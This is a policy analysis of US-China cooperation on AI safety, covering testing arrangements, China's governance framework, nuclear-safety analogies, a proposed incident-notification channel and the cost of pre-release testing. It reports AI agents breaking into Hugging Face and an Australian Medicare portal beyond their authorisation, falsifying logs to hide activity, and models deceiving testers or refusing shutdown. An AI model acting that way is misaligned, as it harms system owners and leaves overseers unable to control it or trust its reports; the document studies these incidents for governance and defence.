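Federal testers see a model before release only if its developer agrees. Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed in May 2026 to give CAISI early versions of their models, according to GigaLaw's *Google, Microsoft, xAI to Share Model AI Programs with White House*. In June, Trump ordered a voluntary scheme for government scrutiny before release. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026) describes the September accord as an apparent move in the other direction, toward companies policing themselves. Under all these arrangements, the company still decides whether to release its model.

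### Chinese rules and guidance

Chinese companies face a legal check that American companies don't. Since August 2023, anyone who offers the Chinese public a generative AI service that could influence public opinion has had to carry out a security assessment and file details with the authorities. Regulators can therefore hold up a launch. But the rules exempt models that a company uses only internally, and the required question bank described earlier mostly concerns forbidden content.

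The AI Safety Governance Framework is China's main official text on weapons and loss of control. TC260, the cybersecurity standards committee, published it in 2024, revised it in 2025 and released version 3.0 on 14 September 2026, according to Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026). The Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, guided the work. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* describes the first version as a "toolbox" for later rules rather than as law.

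Version 2.0 of China's AI Safety Governance Framework already contained much that an American specialist would recognise. Carnegie Endowment (2025) described it as perhaps the Chinese government's most detailed acknowledgement that training gives modern models knowledge useful for weapons. Its proposed remedies included leaving sensitive nuclear, biological, chemical and missile data out of training. SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0* reports that the framework also gave technical recommendations for each stage of a system's life, from development to use.

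Version 3.0 pays much more attention to agents. According to *중국의 섬뜩한 AI 위험 경고*, an article on the South Korean news site OhmyNews, an organisation that uses an agent should give it its own identity and only the permissions it needs, and a person should approve its high-risk actions. When the organisation retires the agent, it should cancel the agent's credentials and shut down any processes still running. The article compares this to how a company hires, supervises and dismisses staff. Version 3.0 also analyses real cases in which models deceived their testers or refused to shut down.

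In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including Alibaba, DeepSeek and Huawei, signed commitments to test their models, protect their data and infrastructure, and be more transparent. Z.ai, then called Zhipu, had already signed an international set of commitments in Seoul in May 2024 alongside Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. The signatories in Seoul promised to publish thresholds for intolerable risk, and not to develop or release a model if they couldn't keep its risks below those thresholds. Because American and Chinese companies made this promise in the same words, specialists could begin by comparing how each company has kept it.

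The framework from Concordia AI and Shanghai AI Laboratory is the one most like an American company's. It has six steps for developers: identifying risks, setting thresholds, analysing the risks, evaluating them against the thresholds, reducing them and assigning responsibility. The thresholds are a yellow line and a higher red line. A model below the yellow line can be released normally. A model between the lines needs stronger protections and a controlled release. If a model crosses the red line, the developer should suspend its development or release.

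OpenAI's two levels look similar to the other system's, but work on a model past the upper threshold might continue with safeguards under one system and stop under the other. A comparison of thresholds therefore has to include what happens when a model crosses them.

Chinese regulators have considerable legal power over public AI services, but they use it mainly to regulate content. Both countries leave most decisions about catastrophic risks to companies. There is little evidence of what companies in China do about these risks, as SemiAnalysis found when it searched for published safety results.

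### One word, several meanings

Chinese has a single word, *anquan*, for both safety and security, and officials use it broadly. On the day version 3.0 came out, the Hong Kong financial site etnet reported six AI risks listed by China's minister of state security, Chen Yixin (*國家安全部部長撰文談AI發展六大風險挑戰*). He put threats such as mass-produced rumours and fake videos to political and ideological security first. Cyberattacks came second, with Anthropic's Mythos as an example. Fourth, he complained that unnamed countries use entity lists and technology controls to hold others back.

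Version 3.0 covers a similar range of risks. Its list includes harm to cultural diversity and "cognitive warfare", according to OhmyNews. The framework also classes supply cuts caused by foreign export controls as a safety risk inherent in AI. If an agenda for the talks listed only "AI safety risks", Chinese officials could raise American chip controls under their own published definition. American officials might see this as an attempt to change the subject, as they did in Geneva.

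Version 2.0 also covered AI's effects on employment and the social order, and people's emotional dependence on chatbots, according to the Carnegie Endowment. American safety frameworks say less about these subjects, but the American government also tests models for political content. For example, CAISI counted Chinese Communist Party narratives in its study of DeepSeek.

Other shared terms could cause quieter misunderstandings:

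| Term | One meaning | Another meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of control | People can no longer direct or stop an AI system | Weapons knowledge spreads to people who shouldn't have it |
| Sandbox | An isolated computer environment that contains a model during a test | A legal scheme that lets companies try a product with some protection from liability |
| Alignment | A model does what its developer intends | A model's answers conform to official values |
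| Audit | An outsider repeats the tests | An outsider checks that a company followed its procedures |

Both meanings of "loss of control" appear in Chinese official guidance. Version 2.0 uses the phrase for the spread of nuclear, biological, chemical and missile knowledge, and separately discusses people losing control of advanced AI. ETV Bharat's *China Backs Global AI Governance Amid Tech Leaders' Warnings* (2026) reports that the Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun called for safeguards to keep AI from "getting out of control". An American listener might have heard only the second meaning. "Sandbox" also has two meanings. Version 3.0 describes legal sandboxes, while Matt Sheehan wants specialists to discuss how to build technical ones.

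Negotiators can avoid much of this by describing an event instead of naming a category. "An agent enters a computer system that its user didn't authorise it to enter" translates well and contains little that export controls could cover. American officials also need to settle their own terms. According to Kumari, Trump's order replacing "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" called for a proposed federal definition within 60 days, by late November.

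### Sharing nuclear safety with a rival

The United States has several times considered helping a rival keep its nuclear weapons safe. The political scientist Jeffrey Ding compared successful and failed cooperation with the Soviet Union, Russia and China. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) summarizes his research and highlights two conditions, the complexity of the technology and the trust between the two sides. Helping with a simple device takes little contact, but a complex one requires engineers to work together closely, and each side may expose secrets in the process.

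The early permissive action links, the weapon locks that American officials described to the Soviet Union, were easy to share. Soviet engineers could build their own version, so neither side had to show the other a weapon. Later American locks were harder to share because designers placed them deep inside the weapon to stop a thief from bypassing them. A full description of such a lock would have revealed part of the weapon's design.

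From 1994, American specialists worked with both Russia and China on guarding nuclear material. In Russia, they helped install fences, sensors and systems for tracking the material, and the cooperation lasted about a decade. It probably helped that American and Russian scientists had been meeting since the late 1980s. Even so, Russia kept Americans out of some of its most sensitive weapons plants.

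The Chinese exchange was smaller. It dealt with ways to guard and account for nuclear material, and the United States didn't share its weapon locks. In 1999 a committee of the US Congress accused China of stealing American warhead designs, and the accusation was enough to end the exchange, even though it concerned different secrets. The current dispute over distillation could end an exchange on AI in the same way.

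These cases are too few to show that trust made the difference. Russia in the 1990s was short of money and competed with the United States much less than the Soviet Union had. It therefore had reasons to accept help, and China doesn't have those reasons today. But complexity explains the contrast between the early locks and the later ones fairly well.

### Can a developer hand over the lock without the model?

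Some AI safeguards are separate from the model, much as the early locks were separate from the weapon. British and American testers could therefore switch off the system-level safeguards of American models when comparing them with Kimi K3. Other safeguards exist only in the model's parameters, along with everything else it has learned.

| Safeguard | Separate from the model? | What a rival could learn |
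|---|---|---|
| Limits on an agent's tools and permissions | Yes | How to confine its own agents |
| Checks on who may use a service | Yes | How to screen customers, and perhaps how to get past the checks |
| Filters that screen requests and answers | Mostly | The general design is harmless, but exact rules help attackers |
| Training a model to refuse | No | A training method that may also improve the model in other ways |
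| Leaving hazardous text out of training | No | A safe method, unless the list of removed text is very detailed |

Sharing a safeguard from the lower half of the table means sharing a training method. The recipient must have the skill and computing power to use it on its own model, and can't easily tell whether it has worked. Ding's argument about complex technology applies here, because the two sides' engineers would need to discuss failed attempts and look at results together.

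The analogy is weak in other ways too. Engineers can publish a lock's design and keep the code secret, but a detailed account of an AI filter may show attackers how to get around it. A nuclear lock doesn't make the weapon more powerful, while methods that make a model follow instructions more reliably make it more useful. And governments owned the weapons, whereas companies own most of the models and would have to agree to describe their protections.

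The review mentions proposals for "Permissive Action Links for AI", modelled on the locks used on nuclear weapons. Such a lock might stop a closed model from using certain tools without authorisation. It would do little to restrict an open-weight model if anyone with a copy could run it without the lock.

Limits on agents look like the best subject for a first exchange. They are mostly separate from the model, and a general description of them reveals little about how to build a better model. Both sides have also addressed the problem in writing. The White House accord covers models that break into systems. China's version 3.0 deals with agents that have too many permissions, receive malicious instructions or leak credentials, according to *Китай разворачивает новую систему кибербезопасности на базе ИИ* on the Azerbaijani news site Zerkalo.

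Each side also has relevant experience. According to The Straits Times, OpenAI has acknowledged that its agents broke into websites, including an Australian government data portal. In China, 251 teams from 151 organisations took part in national trials that involved looking for software vulnerabilities, detecting attacks and identifying suspicious behaviour by AI agents.

### A form, a workshop and a summary

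Specialists could start with a shared form that covers all six practices for one danger at a time. This invented example concerns agents that leave the system they are supposed to work in.

| Field | Example answer |
|---|---|
| Event to prevent | An agent enters a computer system that its user didn't authorise it to enter |
| Threshold | More than 1 unauthorised entry in 200 test runs |
| Test plan | Tasks with an easy but forbidden way out, before release and after each major update |
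| Release decision | The head of safety can delay a launch; the chief executive can overrule this only in writing |
| Security of weights | Outside specialists tried to copy the model within the past year |
| Monitoring after release | A record of every tool that the agent uses; staff examine a sample each week |
| Last incident reviewed | An agent used a password left in a file; the company now removes passwords first |
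| People responsible | A named office for each of four roles |
| Withheld | The test tasks, and the routes that agents found |

Specialists should ask why a developer chose its threshold. If an agent made no unauthorised entries in 200 runs, its true rate on similar tasks could still be about 1.9%, by the Wilson method used earlier. At that rate, if customers gave it a million equally tempting tasks a day, it could break into other systems about 19,000 times daily. Most real tasks are less tempting, so the actual number would probably be far lower, but a threshold that is reasonable for a small trial may be much too loose for a popular product.

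The four roles could come from the European Union. Its code of practice for general-purpose AI requires a company to assign responsibility for four tasks, which are roughly supervising the whole process (risk oversight), managing a particular risk (ownership), helping and checking the managers (support and monitoring), and confirming independently that the system works (assurance). DG CNECT's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), a report from the European Commission's digital department, notes that the company must also give these people enough staff, money, information and computing power. The White House accord has comparable roles but doesn't require companies to resource them. A developer's answer about resources may be more informative than its organisation chart.

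The security of weights needs the most caution, because each government probably sees the other as a possible thief. But each also has an interest in keeping criminals from stealing the other's models. The company therefore reports on the form whether outsiders have attacked its defences, but not what those defences are or whether the attack succeeded.

The next step would be a closed workshop of a day or two for the people who run tests and decide on releases. The companies that signed the accord could use their regular meetings to prepare the American answers. TC260 could prepare the Chinese answers, since 26 research institutes, universities and companies helped it write version 3.0. According to China Daily, Kyle Chan stressed at the Brookings discussion in October that official backing matters, especially a "green light from the top in China".

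The delegations could spend much of the workshop on the same set of test results for a fictional model. The model might have taken over a simulated network in 8 of 40 attempts and given harmful help in 3% of safeguard tests. Each delegation would decide separately whether to release the model, restrict it or hold it back, and write down what further evidence would change its mind. They would then compare answers to see how each side applies its thresholds, without using any real model's scores.

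Afterwards, the two sides would publish a short, jointly approved summary in English and Chinese. It would list the subjects they discussed and the definitions they could and couldn't agree on. A single text would avoid a repeat of September, when the two governments described the same agreement in separate documents. Publishing the summary would also let other countries use the results. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* warns that rules made by a "club" of advanced states can deepen global inequality, a criticism that people also make of the nuclear regime. Guo has said that no country or company can find effective solutions alone.

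### Signs of a ritual

Sheehan hopes the talks will become structured and regular, but regular meetings can continue long after they stop being useful. Officials may enjoy the appearance of cooperation, and companies may use the meetings to advertise that they follow international best practice.

One early sign that the exchange isn't working would be diplomats replacing the people who run tests, because nobody in the room could then answer a detailed question. Another would be forms that report no failures. Every developer has had a safeguard fail, so a delegation that reports only successes is either hiding something or doesn't know what its companies are doing. A third would be a summary that someone could have written before the meeting.

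The delegations could check whether they are learning anything from the exchange. Before each workshop, both would write down the answers they expected from the other side. If they kept guessing right, they would be learning little. Six months later, they could also ask which companies had changed a threshold, a test or a release procedure because of something they heard there. One documented change would be better evidence of learning than several friendly meetings. If two rounds led to no changes, the governments could narrow the exchange to a single problem or send the specialists back to work that needs no meeting, such as repeating each other's published tests.

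## Warning each other of serious incidents

A government may have only hours to explain why a company's AI agent has broken into a rival's computers. The incident channel that Washington and Beijing agreed on in September is meant for such cases. Each side's official text gives it one sentence, as quoted in ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported on 17 November that public statements still didn't specify who would staff the channel, what would trigger a notice or what would happen next. The Shenzhen summit that week brought no major breakthrough, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*.

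| Design question | What the governments have announced | One workable answer |
|---|---|---|
| What is an incident? | "SI incidents" or "AI incidents", undefined | An event that endangers people in the other country or looks like an attack on it |
| When is notice due? | Nothing agreed | Three levels of urgency |
| Who sits at each end? | Nothing | Civilian duty officers, with technical staff on call |
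| What does the first message contain? | Nothing | A page of facts, with the unknowns marked |
| How fast does it go? | Bessent expects prompt notice; no deadline | Within two hours of the government learning of the incident |
| How is it authenticated? | Nothing | Digital signatures |
| What follows? | Nothing | Updates at fixed times, then a joint review |
| How do the two sides rehearse? | Nothing | Weekly test messages and two exercises a year |

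### The Hugging Face and Medicare cases

On the weekend of 11 July 2026, agents running on OpenAI models broke into the American company Hugging Face while OpenAI was testing them. The models were GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable one, according to *What the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident reveals about US-China AI interdependence* (Sherman, 2026). Nearly 700 agents took part and tried to hide their activity by falsifying logs, according to a Reuters report cited by VOA.

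Hugging Face noticed the break-in and stopped it two days later, but didn't know who was responsible. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, described an attack by an autonomous system that had reached some internal datasets and several credentials. The company also reported the attack to law enforcement. OpenAI publicly identified the agents as its own on 21 July, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face*, citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that Hugging Face got confirmation only that week, about ten days after the intrusion.

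The other case involved Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. In June 2026, during an internal training and evaluation exercise, an OpenAI model entered non-public parts of the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service. OpenAI reported no evidence that the model had reached records tied to individual patients. EconoTimes dates the access to June but doesn't say when OpenAI discovered it or notified the Australian government. Without those dates, it's unclear whether a faster incident channel between governments would have helped, since it could have shortened only the time between discovery and notice.

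Both victims were in friendly countries. If Hugging Face had been a Chinese government laboratory, Beijing would have spent ten days investigating a large automated attack by intruders who falsified logs, and would have heard nothing from Washington. Christopher LaRoche, a researcher quoted by The Straits Times, wrote that it was unclear how either government would assure the other that such an incident wasn't a deliberate attack.

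### Which incidents to report

Elmgren and Koh's *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents* defines an incident as a discrete event in which an AI system's malfunction, compromise, misuse or unexpected behaviour endangers life or property and requires an urgent, large-scale response. This excludes slow problems, such as a model that gradually becomes less accurate. Paul Triolo, a consultant on China and technology policy, told VOA he would expect the governments to notify each other when an agent gains unauthorised access to internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan, another analyst who spoke to VOA, expects them to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital.

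Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University proposes a military hotline for unusual operations involving AI. The side responsible could call to explain that the operation was a mistake, that nobody had approved it, or that it was still finding out what had happened. The Straits Times' *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* describes his plan.

The table applies these four tests to the two OpenAI cases, as if the victims had been in the rival country, and to the false American intelligence report about a Chinese cargo ship.

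| Test for giving notice | Hugging Face | Medicare portal | Cargo ship |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised access by an agent (Triolo) | Yes | Yes | No |
| Serious physical or economic harm (Chan) | Doubtful | No | No, because an analyst caught the error |
| Danger that needs an urgent, large-scale response (Elmgren and Koh) | Arguable | No | Doubtful |
| Unusual military operation involving AI (Jiang) | No | No | Probably |

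Triolo's test covers both OpenAI cases, but taken literally it would also require a government to report an agent that guessed the password of a hobby website. The tests based on harm would not cover the Medicare case. An intruder in a government health system is alarming even if it takes nothing, because the owner can't tell whether it is preparing for something worse.

The United States and the Soviet Union dealt with a similar problem in their 1971 agreement on nuclear accidents. Each promised to notify the other immediately of any accidental, unauthorised or unexplained incident involving a possible nuclear detonation that could create a risk of nuclear war. The duty to notify depended on what the incident might lead to, and neither side had to explain an incident before reporting it. Each also had to report signs of interference with its missile warning systems. An AI agreement could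 require notice of any event that the other government might reasonably mistake for a state attack, even if it did little damage.

Elmgren and Koh propose three tiers of use for the channel. An invented version might look like this:

| Level | Trigger | First notice | Recipient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routine | An agent briefly entered a minor private system and has stopped | Next monthly exchange | Technical staff |
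| Urgent | An agent entered a government or essential service, caused serious harm or is still active | Within two hours | Duty officers |
| Leaders | An incident affects nuclear command or a similarly critical system | At once | Duty officers, who alert the leaders |

The top level follows Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution, who told VOA that communication about such systems should quickly reach both countries' leaders.

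### What companies must tell their governments

A two-hour deadline can start only when the government knows about an incident. OpenAI's agents were running on OpenAI's computers, so American officials would normally have learned about them from OpenAI or from a victim who had traced the attack. Each country therefore needs rules that require companies to report incidents to its government.

| Rule | Who reports | What they report | Deadline |
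|---|---|---|---|
| California's frontier AI law, in force since January 2026 | Frontier developers | Catastrophic harm, injuries from loss of control or stolen weights, and some cases of models deceiving their developer | 15 days; 24 hours if life is in imminent danger |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Large frontier developers | Safety incidents | 72 hours |
| China's cybersecurity incident rules, in force since November 2025 | Organisations that run networks in China | Serious incidents in their own networks | 1 hour for critical infrastructure, 4 hours for most others |

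California's law might not have covered the Medicare case, since nobody was hurt. The falsified logs at Hugging Face might have counted as deception, but only if the agents had deceived OpenAI itself and the incident showed a materially greater risk of catastrophe. Reports under the law go to the state's emergency services office, so the federal government would have to wait for California to pass them on. Under the White House accord, reports on a company's controls go to a committee of the company's own board.

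China's deadlines are much shorter, but they apply mainly to victims. A Chinese hospital would have to tell the authorities within hours if an agent broke into its systems, but a Chinese developer whose agent broke into an American hospital would have no equally clear duty to tell Beijing. Chinese rules also require providers of public AI services to report illegal content, but that wouldn't cover an agent breaking into a foreign network.

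The European Union's code of practice requires developers that sign it to report serious incidents within 2 to 15 days, depending on severity, send updates every four weeks and file a final report within 60 days of resolving the problem (Future of Life Institute, 2025). Even two days is slow for a government trying to explain an ongoing intrusion.

Companies also warn one another through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body through which developers share information about threats, weaknesses and worrying capabilities. The Forum takes no part in mandatory incident reporting. Either government could require developers to report within, say, six hours of discovering that an agent has entered someone else's system. That government might have to promise not to treat the first report as an admission of guilt, because company lawyers would otherwise have good reason to hold it back until they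 understood the liability.

Triolo thinks domestic reporting has to come first. Elmgren and Koh agree that it is underdeveloped in both countries, but they would start building the channel anyway, because complete reporting systems could take too long to develop. Helping victims is a good reason to start early. If an AI agent were attacking a hospital, the hospital's government could use the channel to ask whether the agent belongs to the other side, and the other government could then question its companies.

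### What earlier hotlines teach

Washington and Moscow set up their first hotline in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis had shown how slowly their messages travelled. It carried text rather than speech, which gave leaders time to read a message carefully and answer it. Operators tested the line every hour. The two governments used it dozens of times, according to *Seatbelts for Speeders* (Freeman and McFarland, 2026).

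The Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, which opened in Washington and Moscow in 1988, handled routine messages. They took over sending the advance notices that the 1971 agreement required for certain missile launches, and later carried many other arms control messages. This gave their staff regular practice with the equipment and with each other.

The hotlines between the United States and China are a less encouraging example. The two countries have had a line between their presidents since 1998, a defence line since 2008 and a line for cybercrime since 2016. In February 2023, after a US Air Force fighter shot down a Chinese balloon that had crossed into American airspace, Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin tried to call his Chinese counterpart on the defence line. China refused the call, and its defence ministry said the United States had not created the proper atmosphere for a conversation.

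Freeman and McFarland give several reasons for such refusals. Chinese leaders suspect that hotlines encourage risky American behaviour, as a seat belt might encourage a driver to speed. Chinese strategists also see a crisis as a chance to gain an advantage, which a quick conversation could waste. And Chinese officials avoid speaking to Americans until the top leadership has decided how to respond, which can take days.

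But in the autumn of 2020, an American general used the same line to reassure Chinese officials who feared that Trump might start a crisis before the election. China seems to have welcomed a call that gave it information it urgently wanted, and refused one about its own balloon. Two cases prove little, but they suggest that Beijing would more readily accept a warning about an American AI agent in a Chinese network than a demand to explain a Chinese agent in an American one.

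### Who answers, and how

Elmgren and Koh would put the channel in civilian agencies, because governments are especially likely to suspend military contacts during a dispute. On the American side, the State Department could run it with technical help from CAISI. The department already hosts the American Nuclear Risk Reduction Center, which has a diplomat as director and a military officer as deputy. On the Chinese side, the Foreign Ministry could work with the Cyberspace Administration of China, which regulates AI and has the technical staff that the ministry lacks.

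A civilian channel wouldn't be enough for every incident. If an American military system caused one, State Department officials might know less about it than the Chinese officers watching it happen. The civilian duty officers would therefore need a direct line to the defence ministries, and Jiang's military hotline could be used for incidents involving weapons or armed forces.

The existing defence line is too slow to be a good model, since each call requires 48 hours' notice. A text system would be faster and would suit the Chinese chain of command better. Freeman and McFarland cite the risk researcher Christian Ruhl, who suggests letting the recipient acknowledge a message without formally answering it. A junior Chinese officer could then confirm that Beijing had received the warning while senior officials decided how to respond.

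The recipient also has to know that a notice is real. A criminal, or an agent trying to mislead investigators, could send a false one, and AI can now imitate an official's voice. Text with a digital signature is much harder to fake. Each government would keep a secret key on a device that isn't connected to the internet, and give the other side a matching public key in person. The device would sign each message with the secret key, and the recipient would use the public key to check that nobody had changed it. Each message would also include a number and the time, so that nobody could resend an old warning as a new one. The governments could require two officers to approve the signature on an urgent notice.

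### A first notice

Suppose that the Medicare portal had been a Chinese government portal for health statistics. With invented times and details, Washington's first notice might read:

> **Urgent notice 4, first message. 9 June, 14:20 UTC.** An AI agent run by a company in the United States entered non-public parts of your health statistics portal on 8 June, between 02:10 and 05:45 UTC. The company was training the agent and tells us that it did not instruct the agent to enter the portal. The US government did not order this activity. The company discovered the entry at 06:30 UTC today, stopped the agent at 06:50 and informed us at 12:30. It is still checking for other copies of the agent. The agent opened 14 files. The company is still checking them and has so far found no records of individual patients. The attached list shows when the agent opened each file and which internet addresses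 it used. We suggest that you block those addresses and keep your access records. We do not yet know how the agent got in, or whether it entered other systems in your country. We will write again by 20:20 UTC, even if we have nothing new. We ask you to acknowledge receipt, which does not mean that you accept this account.

The notice separates what the government knows from what the company has told it, because early accounts often change. Hugging Face published a detailed reconstruction on 27 July, and later corrected the stated length of the attack and the description of the datasets. Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* reports that on 30 July Hugging Face also corrected what it had said about outsiders' part in the incident. If a government had sent the earlier version to a rival as established fact, the rival could have taken the corrections as evidence that the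 first account was a lie.

Chinese officials would have questions at once:

| Question | A useful early answer | What Washington might withhold |
|---|---|---|
| Is any copy of the agent still active? | When the company last checked, and how | Details of its data centres |
| What task had the company given it? | A short description | The full instructions and training method |
| What did it copy, and where is that now? | A list of files, and confirmation that the company has locked its copies | Very little |
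| Did it enter anything else in China? | Every Chinese address that it contacted | Records about other countries |
| How did it get in? | The route, once investigators know it | The agent's full record of the attack |
| Why did the company take a day to notice? | What its monitoring missed | How it monitors other work |
| How can we check any of this? | Times that the portal's own records should match | Customers' data |

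Chinese engineers could answer the last question mostly on their own. The American account would be more believable if the portal's records showed the same 14 files opened at the same times. If the records also showed a 15th file, the engineers would have something specific to ask about.

The two sides could exchange updates every six hours while an agent remained active, and daily after that. A joint review would follow within about a month. In *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, Godek and Elmgren propose a standing dialogue with four jobs: agreeing on definitions, routinely exchanging information, setting procedures for notifying each other, and holding such reviews. They would base it on the military maritime talks that the two countries have held since 1998. The countries met twice for those talks in 2026 and have already agreed on topics for 2027, according to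 Global Times' *China, US hold military maritime safety talks in Shanghai*.

Outside investigators could make the review more convincing. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI (2026) brought in the security company CrowdStrike and asked the research groups METR and Redwood Research to assess the agents' behaviour. Beijing might want a Chinese or neutral specialist to see some of the same evidence.

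### Practising before a crisis

A weekly test message would show whether the line works and whether someone answers at night. Elmgren and Koh also recommend regular non-emergency exchanges to keep the channel working. The two sides could use these exchanges to discuss incidents that are already public, starting with the one involving Hugging Face.

Twice a year, the American and Chinese teams could rehearse a full incident without telling the duty officers the scenario in advance. They would measure how long it took to get an acknowledgement, a technical answer and a decision from a senior official. Both teams could also read ten short incident descriptions and separately assign each an urgency level. If the Americans called seven urgent and the Chinese only two, the definitions of the levels would need more work. The notice format could build on the OECD's *Towards a Common Reporting Framework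 for AI Incidents*, which gives countries a common way to describe an incident but leaves each free to decide how to respond.

### Could a warning do harm?

A notice can reveal that a company's security failed, what its model can do and how quickly its government found out. When an agent has entered the recipient's own system, the sender gives away little by reporting it, because the recipient could learn much of this from its records. A theft is harder to report. If criminals stole an American model's parameters, Beijing would learn from a warning that an unguarded copy existed, and Chinese intelligence might look for it. Washington could instead describe the attacks the thieves might attempt, without naming the model or saying where it might be. Triolo expects the channel's survival in tense periods to depend on how well both sides protect sensitive information.

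A government could also attack deliberately and then send a notice calling it an accident. Elmgren and Koh would exclude clearly hostile acts by states from the channel, but the recipient may not know whether an incident was deliberate. Suppose, using invented numbers, that Beijing thinks 20% of intrusions by American agents are deliberate. It expects Washington to report 80% of the accidents and to send a false accident notice after 40% of the deliberate attacks. Among 100 intrusions, it would then expect 64 honest notices and 8 false ones, so receiving a notice should lower its estimate of the chance that an intrusion was deliberate from 20% to about 11%.

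| What Beijing receives | Chance that the intrusion was deliberate |
|---|---:|
| Nothing yet | 20% |
| An accident notice | 11% |
| No notice by the deadline | 43% |

The notice reassures Beijing only because Beijing expects honest notices more often than false ones. If it thought Washington would also send a notice after 80% of deliberate attacks, the chance would stay at 20% whether or not a notice arrived. The most persuasive notices therefore contain information an attacker would want to keep secret, such as an intrusion the victim hadn't noticed or addresses the victim can use to block the agent.

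The last line of the table also shows a risk to the sender. Once a government reports most accidents, its silence about one looks suspicious, even if it is silent only because a company hasn't told it about the accident. Weak domestic reporting is therefore more dangerous after the channel opens than before.

Kahn (2026), in *Beijing and Washington agree to talk about an AI hotline*, argues that a warning wouldn't stop an AI system that was attacking banks and had copied itself onto servers around the world. A message to Beijing might help Chinese banks protect themselves, but stopping the system would take agreement on matters such as who disconnects which servers and who may order a cloud company to cut off a customer. Triolo has suggested a crisis management mechanism with red lines for cyber operations, biosecurity and stolen models. Brookings considers this too ambitious for the next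 phase of talks.

The Chinese complaint about seat belts could also apply to AI if companies took more risks in testing because they knew their government could always explain the result. The joint reviews could count accidents by company. If a government received three notices about the same developer in a year, it would have good reason to ask why that company was still running agents that could reach the internet.

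## Limiting the delay to new models

Testing a model takes time that its developer could spend selling it or building the next one. A government that asks for tests may therefore shorten its country's lead, the time by which its best models are ahead of a rival's. There are five ways that cooperation on safety can delay a developer or help its competitors catch up.

| Cost | How it arises | What is known about its size |
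|---|---|---|
| Waiting for tests | A finished model stays off the market | Up to 30 days under a US order of June 2026 |
| Staff and computing | Specialists and chips serve the testers instead of the next model | Few public figures |
| Fixes | The developer retrains the model or adds safeguards | Days to months, depending on the fault |
| Disclosure | A competitor learns something useful | No public measurement |
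| Limits on training | Work on the next model starts later or goes more slowly | 60 to 90 days in one proposal for American law |

Computing for the tests can be cheap. The 84 runs on a simulated network in the earlier example would cost about $7,100. Skilled staff are harder to find. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January, moves 100 staff to safety* that Anthropic moved dozens of technical employees, mostly from teams that train and run its models, to safety and security projects. It then began moving more than 100 others, including some senior technical leaders.

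Some of this delay would occur without cooperation. If a test reveals a fault that the developer would have had to repair anyway, the test only brings the repair forward. Disclosure takes little time but can shorten a developer's lead. The June order promises developers confidentiality and protection for their intellectual property, according to CyberScoop's *Trump administration releases scaled-back AI executive order*. A rival government could promise the same, but a developer would have less reason to believe it.

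### Two weeks, 30 days or 90

On 2 June 2026 Trump signed an order under which developers may let federal agencies examine their most capable models for up to 30 days before wider release. According to Prairie Public's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (2026), the order rules out using this scheme to create "mandatory governmental licensing".

A draft of the order in May had allowed 90 days for review. Trump called off the signing and told reporters that he "didn't like certain aspects of it", according to CyberScoop's *Trump postpones executive order focused on AI security*. Tech Times' *Trump AI Executive Order Signed* (2026), citing Semafor, reports that Elon Musk, Meta's Mark Zuckerberg and the investor David Sacks each phoned him shortly before the ceremony to argue that even a voluntary 90-day review would slow American companies relative to Chinese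 ones. Industry executives wanted about two weeks, while OpenAI supported the original order. Thirty days was a political compromise, so it is weak evidence of how long a good test takes.

The public may also wait longer than 30 days. Roll Call (2026) explains that this period comes before release to "trusted partners", who get the model early to help protect critical infrastructure. If those partners had the model to themselves for another month, the total wait would double.

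The law firm Skadden's briefing *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (2026) advises developers to consider whether their release schedules need to allow for the review. But Sacks called the shorter period "a game changer" because companies could comply without delaying a release. Either could be right, depending on the company. One that already spends a month on its own tests can let federal testers work at the same time, but one that tests for a week can't.

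The White House finalised the detailed framework in August without releasing it, CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reports. Chinese officials who wanted to match the American waiting period would therefore not know its exact terms.

Figures for how long official tests take are hard to find. CAISI had completed more than 40 assessments by May 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*, but the total doesn't show how long any of them took. The best clue is that preliminary results from the British and American cyber test of Kimi K3 came out seven days after Moonshot began offering the model. An uplift study in biology would take longer because it needs human participants.

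### What a 21-day test would cost

If American developers add 21 days of testing before each release and Chinese developers add none, the United States gives up 21 days of its lead. That is about 17% of a four-month lead (21 of about 122 days), or about 10% of a seven-month lead.

| Extra delay on one side | Four-month lead | Seven-month lead | Twelve-month lead |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 14 days (what industry wanted) | 11% | 7% | 4% |
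| 21 days (the example) | 17% | 10% | 6% |
| 30 days (the June order's limit) | 25% | 14% | 8% |
| 90 days (the May draft's limit) | 74% | 42% | 25% |

If both sides wait 21 days, the Americans' lead stays the same, but both sides lose three weeks of sales, and a developer in a third country that doesn't test gets closer to both. If the Americans wait 21 days and the Chinese 14, the Americans lose only seven days of their lead.

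Four and seven months are the low and high ends of UK AISI's 2026 estimate of how far open-weight models trail the best closed ones in cyber skills. CAISI estimated a gap of eight months for DeepSeek V4 Pro across five fields, which would put the loss from the delay at about 9%. Mathur reports that Anthropic's Dario Amodei says American and Chinese models are generally six to 12 months apart, but this is Amodei's judgement rather than a measurement.

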